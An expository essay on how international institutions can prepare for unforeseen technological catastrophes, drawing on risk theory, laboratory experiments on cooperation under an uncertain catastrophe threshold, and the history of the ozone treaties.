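# Institutions for preparing against technological catastrophes that cannot be foreseen

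## What it means to prepare for an unforeseen danger

International cooperation against catastrophe usually starts from a known danger, such as nuclear war or climate change. A smaller body of theory and practice deals with technological catastrophes that nobody has yet identified. It includes treaties with open-ended wording, national planning systems, stockpiles, research programmes and some proposals that have never been put into practice. Health and environmental agencies have the longest experience in this field, because new diseases and pollutants have surprised them for decades.

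The people who set up an institution write a mandate that covers what its staff should watch for, what they may do and how much they may spend. If the danger is unforeseen, they can't specify what to watch for, and if they could, ordinary methods of preparation would apply. They therefore have to base the mandate on something else, such as a kind of harm, a forbidden purpose or a stock of useful skills.

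### Degrees of ignorance

The phrase "unknown risk" covers at least three situations. In the mildest, people know what the danger is but not how large it would be or when it might come. Solar geoengineering is an example. A state could spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and researchers already list drought, acid rain and ozone depletion among the possible side effects. They cannot say how bad these would be or when a government might start, but planners can still model the effects and diplomats can argue over who should decide whether to do it.

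People can foresee the general danger of an engineered pathogen without knowing which organism will appear or what drug will stop it. They know that it would infect people and spread, and that laboratories, hospitals and vaccines would matter.

Other dangers are of a kind that nobody has yet conceived, so every example comes from hindsight. In 1900, before physicists knew that atoms had nuclei, no official could have put a fission bomb on a list of threats. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, takes nuclear weapons as its model case and notes that only six years separated Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt from Hiroshima. The time institutions have to act on such a danger runs from when someone first describes it to when it first does harm. Those six years passed largely in wartime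 secrecy, so an international body could have made little use of them.

An unforeseen risk is a danger that nobody had described specifically enough to plan against before it appeared. This includes a new pathogen and a danger nobody had conceived of, but not the side effects of geoengineering. A danger can still be unforeseen if novelists or scientists have described it, since many of their descriptions are too vague for planners to use.

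An unforeseen danger differs from both risk and deep uncertainty. Following a distinction the economist Frank Knight made in 1921, many writers reserve "risk" in the strict sense for cases where one can attach probabilities to outcomes, as an insurer does with house fires. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* also includes disagreement about the system's boundaries and how much each outcome matters. Geoengineering fits that description well. The parties to such a dispute know what they disagree about, so an analyst can run each party's assumptions through a model and look for a policy that does tolerably under all of them. An unforeseen danger causes no dispute, because nobody has raised it. A policy that works in many imagined futures may also work in one that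 nobody imagined, but no one can check this beforehand.

### Two models of cooperation, and what they take as given

The game-theoretic model treats states as players who know what each outcome is worth to them. Protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose that each of ten states can pay 5 towards a safeguard, and that each payment brings a benefit of 1 to all ten. If all pay, each ends up with 10 − 5 = 5, and if none pays, each has 0. A state that doesn't pay while the other nine do has 9, and a state that pays alone has 1 − 5 = −4. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 4 if it doesn't pay. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Suppose instead that the safeguard works only if all ten pay, and is then worth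 10 to each. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to contribute if enough others do. A state that expects the other nine to pay gains 5 by joining them, but if it expects any of them to drop out, it saves 5 by not paying. In both games, every player knows these numbers when deciding whether to pay. Experimenters have relaxed this assumption a little by hiding from players how much joint effort they need to avoid a catastrophe, a condition known as threshold uncertainty.

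The institutional model starts from states that could gain by cooperating but do not trust one another. Treaties and organisations help them cooperate by supplying information, monitoring whether they keep their promises, and bringing the same governments together year after year, so that cheating now has consequences later. Political scientists call the rules, procedures and bodies through which states cooperate on one subject a regime. This model requires less prior knowledge than the game-theoretic one, because a regime's scientists can work out the costs and benefits after the governments have signed. But it assumes that the subject is already known, since governments cannot make promises or inspect compliance without specifying what the promises cover.

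Both models depend on a named danger. Without one, the ten states could not even tell which of the two games they were in. The Future of Humanity Institute brief describes a related pricing problem. In an ordinary market, a few speculators who take a strange scenario seriously can move the price of insuring against it, even if everyone else ignores it. For a global public good, all the parties have to agree on how to value the risk, and they have no past event to value it by. Ignorance might also help, though, because a government that cannot tell whether it will be the source of the next danger or its first victim has less reason to bargain for a rule that favors it.

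### Why researchers think the unnamed part matters

The Oxford brief, written by seven researchers, discussed synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (making advanced goods, including weapons, without central factories) and artificial general intelligence. It nevertheless proposed that governments address "the class of unprecedented risks as a whole", because analysts can assess these dangers in similar ways and the prudent responses are often the same. It also argued that many of the risks were too poorly understood, or too distant, for anyone to be confident in a policy against one specific outcome, so governments would do better to prepare to act fast. Its suggestions included a contact point where scientists could report safety worries anonymously, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, and emergency plans that would still work if key decision-makers fell ill.

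The brief also estimates the value of protection. World output of $70 trillion a year, discounted at 3%, has a present value above $2,000 trillion. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread over a century is 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe wiped out a tenth of that present value, or $200 trillion, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year. This result is proportional to the 10% estimate, which came from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who are unlikely to have been a cross-section of informed opinion. The brief's case is also limited because all four of its technologies already have names, and "unprecedented" in its title therefore means something weaker than "unforeseen".

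Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the seven, later estimated the unnamed part separately in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance that unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 30. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through an irreversible collapse or dystopia. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post that works through his table, calculates that this is about 33 times his figure for either nuclear war or climate change, each of which he put at about 1 in 1,000. A separate entry for "other" human-made risks, at about 1 in 50, covers speculative dangers that have names, such as nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. *Critical review of The Precipice* reports his total for all existential risks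 as 1 in 6.

The 1 in 30 estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. Ord warned readers against taking his numbers as completely objective and wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for this one means anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90. The forum post questions even that range, because doubt about the order of magnitude may remain reasonable after years of study. Estimates of asteroid risk can at least draw on craters and orbits, but there are no comparable data for unforeseen dangers. One reader of the post observed that the predicted events are too few for anyone to test how well Ord's beliefs are calibrated. The best support for taking unforeseen dangers seriously is probably a much looser historical argument, that the twentieth century produced at least one danger of this size that nobody could have listed at its start.

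Even organisations that accept the argument have trouble keeping their attention on unknown risks. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, listed "Unknown Consequences" among its twelve risks. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Annual Report 2018* (2018) still had a chapter on governing unknown risks. The contents page of the *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists no such chapter, and the foundation's home page describes a report on five dangers, all of them named. When Ord gave a talk on how the risks had changed since his book, he chose climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Talks and reports have limited room, so these omissions are only weak evidence. But a named danger has experts, data and regular news coverage, so it could plausibly crowd out a danger that has none of these.

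### Anticipation and resilience

The oldest argument about how to spend money on unforeseen dangers comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In his terms, anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, defines resilience as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. Wildavsky wrote it days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to oppose critics who wanted guarantees of safety before anyone built anything new.

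Wildavsky argued against relying on anticipation alone. He reasoned that people can foresee a danger only from experience or from theory. If they refuse the experience as too risky, they are left with theory, and they can imagine endlessly more evils than have actually happened. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small producers cannot compete, and large organisations take over. A danger that nobody guarded against then does more damage, because society has spent the resources it needed for recovery, and large organisations tend to respond uniformly, late and wrongly. Wildavsky preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and to rely on variety for the rest, which in energy meant not depending on any single source. He sought a balance between anticipation and resilience because he thought resilience alone would overload society's capacity to respond.

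Nine years later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky extended the argument into a general theory that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but usually does better by learning from error. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*, a paper on health care, quotes the book's definition of resilience, "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", and takes from the book a distinction between passive resilience, which is a return to normal, and active resilience, which is a deliberate effort to get better at handling surprises.

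People can learn from an error only if they survive it. The Future of Humanity Institute researchers wrote that people cannot rely on trial and error with unprecedented technological risks, because the first event could kill hundreds of millions. Wildavsky accepts this principle by making an exception for large-scale harm, but the exception gives no practical guidance because nobody knows the scale of an unforeseen danger in advance. Resilience can also become an excuse for neglect. *The Transboundary Crisis*, a 2018 article on crises that cross borders, notes that the people who stayed behind in New Orleans when Hurricane Katrina struck were the poor, the elderly and the sick, who had no means to bounce back. The ability to recover has to be funded before the disaster.

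The same disagreement appears in the two main surveys of how the world governs unknown risks. In *Unknown risks*, a chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation, Tzezana (2018) argues that many future global catastrophic risks are probably still unknown, and he leans towards anticipation. He describes governments that collect "wild cards", improbable futures that would have a massive impact. A centre in Singapore studies them, and the US Marines have had their own people write science fiction. Analysts then look for weak signals, hints that a wild card is becoming more plausible. Nearly all of this work served national interests. The European Union sponsored two multinational projects, FESTOS and iKnow, but their results did not reach the agenda of any other international body or lead to a coordinating organisation. Tzezana concludes that constructing scenarios ahead of time is the only way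 to prepare for the unexpected. That seems too strong, because once somebody has written a scenario in useful detail, the danger in it is no longer unforeseen. The method reduces the number of unforeseen dangers but does nothing about the rest, apart from whatever general skill the planners gain by practising.

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a review that first appeared in 2019, lean towards resilience. They found no well-established global arrangements for identifying unknown catastrophic risks and no central body with the power to foresee them. They would not neglect foresight, but they rank general preparedness and response above it, partly because these also help against known risks. Most usefully, they observe that people who do not know the source of a danger still know what they want to protect, namely human, animal and plant life and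 the stability of the systems that support it, and an institution can organise itself around protecting these things.

Some evidence from Covid-19 supports their ranking. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* examined media releases from New South Wales and Ontario and found that in the early months officials mostly prepared for more of the problems they already knew, namely more patients and more demand on hospitals, and seldom for new kinds of problems. Media releases are weak evidence of internal planning, since officials also use them to reassure the public. Still, pandemics are a kind of danger that every health ministry knows, and dangers of an unknown kind must be harder to imagine.

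### Three questions for every mechanism

Mechanisms as different as a weapons treaty and a food reserve can be compared by asking what their designers had to know in advance. Under a risk-informed approach, planners rank identified risks by estimated likelihood and harm and spend accordingly. They need a list of risks and often a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, which is the single severe but plausible version that a government plans against. Planners who take an all-hazards approach need to know less, because they prepare for the effects and tasks that different emergencies share, whatever the cause. Treaty drafters can use a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans items by the purpose they serve. They need to know only that purpose in advance, so the rule can cover items not yet invented. Generic capacity means staff, stocks, factories or skills that are useful against many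 dangers, including unnamed ones. The people who build it need only a fair guess about what will be useful.

A trigger is the condition that starts a duty, a power or a payment. If drafters define it by cause, a danger with a cause they did not think of may never activate it. If they define it by harm, an unforeseen danger can activate it, though only after the harm has begun. Rhodes and Kemp note that health surveillance may detect the effects of a novel risk before anyone has identified its source, which gives harm-based triggers some chance of working in time. Drafters can also leave the decision to somebody's judgement. That person may act early, but may equally give way to political pressure and not act.

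Evidence of how well a mechanism performs comes from a real surprise in some cases, and only from an exercise or an economist's model in others. A mechanism that has never been used may be well designed or merely lucky, and good performance against a danger its designers expected is weak evidence of how it would handle one they did not.

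## Experiments on cooperation when the danger point is unknown

Economists have tested in the laboratory how well people cooperate to prevent a catastrophe when they don't know how much effort that will take. The players in these games are less ignorant than anyone facing an unforeseen danger, because they know that the catastrophe exists and what would stop it. But the experimenters could withhold one piece of knowledge at a time and see whether the players still cooperated, which nobody can do with real governments.

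### How a threshold changes the game

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked out the theory that most of these experiments test. He took the usual economic model of an environmental treaty, a prisoners' dilemma, and added a threshold of combined effort below which every country suffers a catastrophic loss. If a country's share decides whether the threshold is reached, the country will contribute it out of self-interest. The threshold therefore turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which a treaty can succeed merely by assigning each country its share.

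The loss has to be large to deter countries from cutting back, though. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together supply 600 units of effort, or 30 each. Every unit brings a benefit of 1 to every country, and costs rise so steeply that 30 units cost a country 450. A country that cuts back to 1 unit, which is all it would supply if there were no threshold, saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits. It gains 420.5, so only a catastrophe that costs it at least that much will deter it. For the group, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile if it would cost each country at least 50. If the loss per country is between 50 and 420.5, the countries are still in a prisoners' dilemma, even though they know exactly where the threshold lies.

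Barrett used an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues to show how a treaty could help. Six students received €40 each and had to collect €120 over ten rounds without communicating. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett then imagined the same players signing a treaty under which each pays €20. If one withdrew, the other five would do best to pay €84 in total, leaving €36 for the player who withdrew. That player would pay it and keep €4, because refusing would also leave €4 on average. Since staying in the treaty leaves each player €20, nobody gains by withdrawing.

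Uncertainty about the threshold spoils this. A country that does slightly less than its share brings on the whole loss if the threshold is known, but raises the chance of the loss only slightly if it isn't. Suppose that in the example with 20 countries the threshold might lie anywhere from 590 to 610. To be safe, each country must now supply 30.5 units, the last of which costs it about 30.5. That unit brings the country a benefit of 1 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a twentieth, so the loss must be at least 590 to make supplying it worthwhile. Barrett's table gives 8,703 instead, which doesn't seem to follow from his formula for a country's best response, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But both figures are above the 420.5 needed when the threshold is known, while the loss at which safety is worthwhile for the group rises only from 50 to 55.

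Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. If countries care only about average results, they can reason the same way using the expected loss instead of the actual one. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date but not how much would break. Barrett concedes that we will never know whether the repairs prevented a crisis or the fears were overblown.

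### The first experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game, and the instructions did not mention the climate. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1.00. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. In the basic version, a group had to buy at least 150 chips, or each member lost €15. Each player had €11 for buying chips and another €20 that could not be spent, so nobody could lose money overall. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

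A fair share in the basic version is 15 chips, which cost a player €6.00 and return €0.75 to that player. Each player ends with €32.50 if all ten buy that many, and with €16 if nobody buys any.

In the second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel on the screen set the uncertain values after the players had bought their chips.

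When the loss and the threshold were both known, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When only the loss was uncertain, all ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When only the threshold was uncertain, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both were uncertain, seven groups had no chance, and the other three had chances of 9%, 14% and 20%. All four groups that had any chance failed to avoid the catastrophe when the wheel was spun. On average, groups bought 151 and 156 chips in the two versions with a known threshold, and 77 and 80 in the two with an uncertain threshold.

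Barrett and Dannenberg found that an uncertain loss does not harm cooperation, but they tested only losses larger than the cost of a fair share. The smallest possible loss was €10, and a fair share cost €5.25 after the payback, so a player who trusted the others did better by contributing, whatever number the wheel picked. According to the theory, a loss of anything from nothing to €30 should have worked as well, because the average is the same, but they did not test this.

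### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg then varied how much the players knew about the threshold. The theory gives an exact prediction for the chip game. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, and a group's total is already inside that range. One more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/W. Safety saves the buyer €15, so the chip is worth €15/W to them, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1.00, so it is worth buying only if 15/W is at least 0.95, that is, if W is at most 15.8.

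Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived the same dividing line. They divided the €15 loss by the €1.00 price of an expensive chip minus its €0.05 payback, which gives 15 / (1.00 − 0.05) = 15.8. The players are in a coordination game if the range is narrower than this, and in a prisoners' dilemma if it is wider, though everyone would still gain if everyone paid. At a width of 100, one more €1.00 chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2.00 to the ten players together.

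Barrett and Dannenberg ran three new versions with 300 more students and compared them with two versions from the first experiment. The top and bottom rows of the table repeat the results of those two earlier versions and do not retest them.

| Threshold (chips) | Width | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Average group total | Groups certain of safety | Players who kept their pledge or gave more |
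|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation dropped where the theory predicted. At a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain of safety still had a 30% to 80% chance of it, so counting only the four that were certain understates how well these players did. Certainty was also harder to reach for them than for players who knew the threshold, because 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten people, so some had to buy 16 while others bought 15. At a width of 20, the best group bought 139 chips, one fewer than the minimum for any chance of safety. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test any width between 10 and 20, so cooperation might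 break down anywhere in that interval.

The theory is less accurate about how much people contribute. It predicts that players above the dividing line will buy nothing, yet groups there bought between 55 and 139 chips. Many players bought exactly their ten cheap chips, and some explained this as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. These purchases did almost nothing to protect against the catastrophe, because even 100 cheap chips would only bring a group to the bottom of the widest range.

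The players understood the odds. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the threshold, the average guess was close to 150 in every version. But players trusted one another less as the range of possible thresholds widened. When the range was 10 wide, 47% trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with 27% at a width of 20 and 10% at 100. Players felt most betrayed at a width of 20, where 30% felt betrayed "very much". At 100 only 16% did, probably because they had expected little from the others.

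The limit of about 16 chips is specific to this game. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the same formula would put the limit at 100 chips, and the players in the last row, who failed badly, should have been able to succeed. In theory, cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the catastrophe is worse, but none of these experiments tested this by raising the loss.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

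In real life, people may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a warning can rescue a group that started without knowing the threshold. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six, with ten groups in each version of the experiment. Each player had $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. The players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6.

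In one version, the players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three, they started out knowing only that it lay between $0 and $240. In one of these, they learned nothing more. In another, they received an unexpected message before round 6 that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 (within 30% of $120). In the last, the message gave a narrower range of $108 to $132 (within 10%).

With a known threshold, the average probability of avoiding the catastrophe was 90%. It was 42% with no warning, 38% with the wide warning and 61% with the narrow one. The narrow warning clearly made people give more in the last five rounds. But with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

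The low figure for the wide warning partly reflects how the experimenters measured success. A group that had collected $100 had a 42% chance of having met the threshold when it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, but only a 22% chance when the range shrank to $84 to $156. Groups that received the wide warning gave slightly more than those that received none, an average of $109 against $101. Nine of ten groups collected at least $120 when the threshold was known, compared with three with no warning, four with the wide warning and seven with the narrow one. By this measure the narrow warning again did best among the groups with an unknown threshold, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

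Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning collected the $132 that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues found this worrying, because it would have been enough for each player to give $22 instead of $20. But self-interest explains the result fairly well. A player who has given $22 has $18 left and stands to lose 90% of it, or $16.20. Since the range is $24 wide, the last dollar lowers the chance of that loss by 1/24, which saves the player about $0.68 on average, less than the dollar given. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would stop at a group total of about $125, and the groups collected $124 on average.

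These players coped better with uncertainty than the Magdeburg students, whose chance of safety was close to zero when the range was 100 chips wide. They could watch one another contribute over ten rounds, and since the threshold might have been very low, every dollar improved their chances from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning must reduce uncertainty to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold. That figure depends heavily on the game. The range of 135 to 165 chips is also 10% either side of its midpoint, and no Magdeburg group that faced it had any chance of safety.

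### An uncertain threshold compared with none

People who know that a threshold exists, but not where it lies, still contribute more than people who face no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had another 100 students play the chip game without a catastrophe, so that each chip only paid €0.05 to everyone. Groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold lay between 100 and 200 and 151 when the players knew it was 150. The theory predicts no purchases in the first two cases. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that diplomats were right to present climate change as dangerous rather than merely gradual, because countries probably cut their emissions more as a result.

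The extra 28 chips gave almost no protection, though, because nine of the ten groups with the uncertain threshold were still certain to cross it. Such extra contributions would matter only where each one helps even if the threshold is crossed, as with cutting emissions, or where the real threshold is lower than anyone supposed.

### Students, small stakes and no institutions

Most of these players were students, and a negotiator who answers to a government may behave differently. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that nearly all comparable experiments use students, but that doesn't show the practice is harmless. A better reply is that the same kind of student succeeded at a width of 10 and failed at a width of 20. Using students might affect how many chips the players bought overall, but it can hardly explain that difference.

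The stakes were also small. Multiplying every amount in the chip game by a million would leave the dividing line at 15.8, because it depends only on the ratio of the loss to the cost of prevention. Larger stakes could still change behaviour if people do not treat a ruinous loss as a larger version of a small one. Most of the Magdeburg students were averse to risk, and this had no visible effect on what they bought, but none of them could be ruined. Barrett discusses a model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which people dread ruin without limit. If governments were like that, each would spend heavily on prevention whatever the others did, and there would be no cooperation problem. So the experiments may be too pessimistic about dangers that could end a country or a civilisation, though the attention such dangers have received so far gives little reason to think so.

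The most serious objection is that the experiments lacked institutions. The players were anonymous, could exchange only numbers and had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. Barrett and Dannenberg note that communication works best face to face and in small groups, which is closer to how diplomats meet. On the other hand, ten identical players can easily see what a fair share is, while states of different size and wealth have to argue about it.

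Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from the experiments that countries need the missing institutions. If fear of the threshold doesn't make countries contribute, they need another reason to, such as the one the ozone treaties created by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett's other example is an oil pollution agreement that set technical standards for tankers, which became more attractive to each country as others adopted them. Neither method needs a known threshold, but in both cases the negotiators knew what they were trying to prevent.

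### Removing what the players knew

The players in all of these experiments knew that a catastrophe was possible, what it would cost them and which action would prevent it, so the rest of this section is inference from the numbers in the games.

Players may, first, be unsure whether the danger is real. With a threshold of exactly 150 chips, a fair share costs €5.25 after the payback and prevents a loss of €15, so it is worth paying only if the player thinks the danger is at least 35% likely to exist. At a width of 10, the required probability is 63%, because the last expensive chip has to return €0.95 and its expected return is €1.50 times the probability that the danger is real. Few people would assign so high a probability to a danger that nobody has described. The required probabilities would be lower if the loss were much larger, but someone would first have to estimate that loss.

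Now suppose that the danger is certain but only one of two kinds of expensive chip will work, and the players can't tell which. At a width of 10, each chip is worth €0.80 (half of €1.50, plus the €0.05 payback) and no longer earns back its price. Two equally plausible countermeasures are therefore enough to turn the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma. A measure that works against either danger would keep its full value, which is an argument for generic capacity even if it costs somewhat more.

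Players who know nothing of the catastrophe would receive the same instructions as in the game without a threshold, and would presumably play the same way. The ten groups in that game bought between 22 and 75 chips, which would have been too few to avoid catastrophe if there had been a hidden threshold at 150, or even at 76.

A warning of an unforeseen danger would also come later than the warning in the Australian experiment. Those players had already contributed for five rounds when the message arrived, because they knew from the start that there was a danger to prevent. If they had first heard of it in round 6, the six players could have collected at most $120 in the remaining five rounds. With a threshold between $108 and $132, that would have given them at best an even chance of reaching it. The first reports of a new danger are also likely to be vague, and vague warnings had little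 effect in the experiment.

The games suggest two ways to get people to prepare without naming a danger. One is to choose preparations that are useful in ordinary times. The players who faced no catastrophe still bought 49 chips per group because the chips paid something back, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite strong evidence from other experiments that people contribute more when the payback is higher. If each cheap chip had paid its buyer more than its €0.10 price, every player would have had reason to buy all ten without cooperation. The same should hold for a laboratory or stockpile that a country would want anyway, though the country will build only as much as its ordinary needs justify.

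A treaty can also enforce the contribution itself. It can require each member to pay into a fund or keep a certain number of trained staff, and withhold benefits from those that don't, without specifying how the money or staff will be used. Inspectors can check whether a state has paid. But governments would first have to agree on how much to demand, and without a known threshold, any figure would be partly arbitrary.

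## The ozone treaties and the theory of international institutions

The treaties that protect the ozone layer deal with a danger that nobody suspected when the technology behind it came into use. Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation high in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy it. Companies had sold these chemicals for more than forty years before any scientist discovered this, and governments took another thirteen years to agree on limits. The case shows what institutions can do after an unforeseen danger is discovered, and scholars have offered both the game-theoretic and the institutional model as explanations of it.

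### A refrigerant chosen for its safety

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs could replace these gases and were neither toxic nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated this to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in aerosol cans, air conditioners and foam.

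CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them harmless near the ground but also lets them last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and he and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard. A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split CFC molecules and release their chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, and a second reaction frees the chlorine to break up another, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

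For eleven years, ozone loss from CFCs remained a prediction. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s, but production continued elsewhere. On 22 March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third.

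No model had predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica. Chemists had expected a slow loss of a few per cent over many decades. They had not accounted for the reactions of chlorine and bromine on cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic air, as NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains. Scientists had identified the danger and studied it for a decade, yet the hole was still a large surprise. They were still arguing about its cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The first version of the protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to stop increasing their use of three halons, bromine compounds found in fire extinguishers.

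Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his prize lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge or instruments to identify the problem. Governments could safely take thirteen years to get from the warning to the treaty only because chlorine works slowly. The success of the ozone treaties is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would have coped with a faster danger.

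### How the treaties work

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty in which governments recognise a problem and set up procedures, leaving binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Its members promised to do research, share data and take appropriate measures against harm from human activities that change the ozone layer. Even governments that doubted Molina and Rowland could sign, because it committed them to little. The conference that adopted the convention also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue talks on a protocol about CFCs, so the negotiators already had a forum and a timetable when news of the ozone hole came out.

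Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties must review their controls at least every four years, and at least a year before each review they convene panels of experts. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects on health and nature, and a third whether users have workable substitutes. The leaders of the scientific panel also bring emerging issues to the parties' regular meetings, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). Scheduled reviews and the judgement of scientists can therefore both prompt the parties to consider a problem before any harm is visible.

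When the panels report that the rules are too weak, the parties can change them in two ways. One is an adjustment, which tightens the limits on a chemical already on the treaty's lists. The parties try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing and most of the industrial countries. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN sends it out, under a clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the parties agreed on the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990 and that these took effect on 7 March 1991. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* prints the next set, from 1992, in place of the original text.

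An amendment adds a new chemical or a new kind of duty, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments are slower to take effect. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. By 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaties' permanent staff. Governments kept their individual veto over which chemicals they must control, though they gave it up over how strict the controls should be.

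Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol bars parties from trading the listed chemicals with countries that stay out, and the ban later extended to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty also rewarded poorer countries for joining. Those that used little of the chemicals received extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by industrial countries, paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes.

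The Kigali Amendment dealt with a problem that the treaty had helped to create. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 consumption of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year. After seven years of talks, the parties agreed to cut HFC consumption by 80–85% in stages ending between 2036 and 2047. They justified using an ozone treaty for this by citing the Vienna Convention's broad duty to protect health and the environment against adverse effects. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

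### Cheating, and the present state of the ozone layer

The parties had agreed to end nearly all production of CFCs by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of these gases, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting production close to zero. A year later, Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

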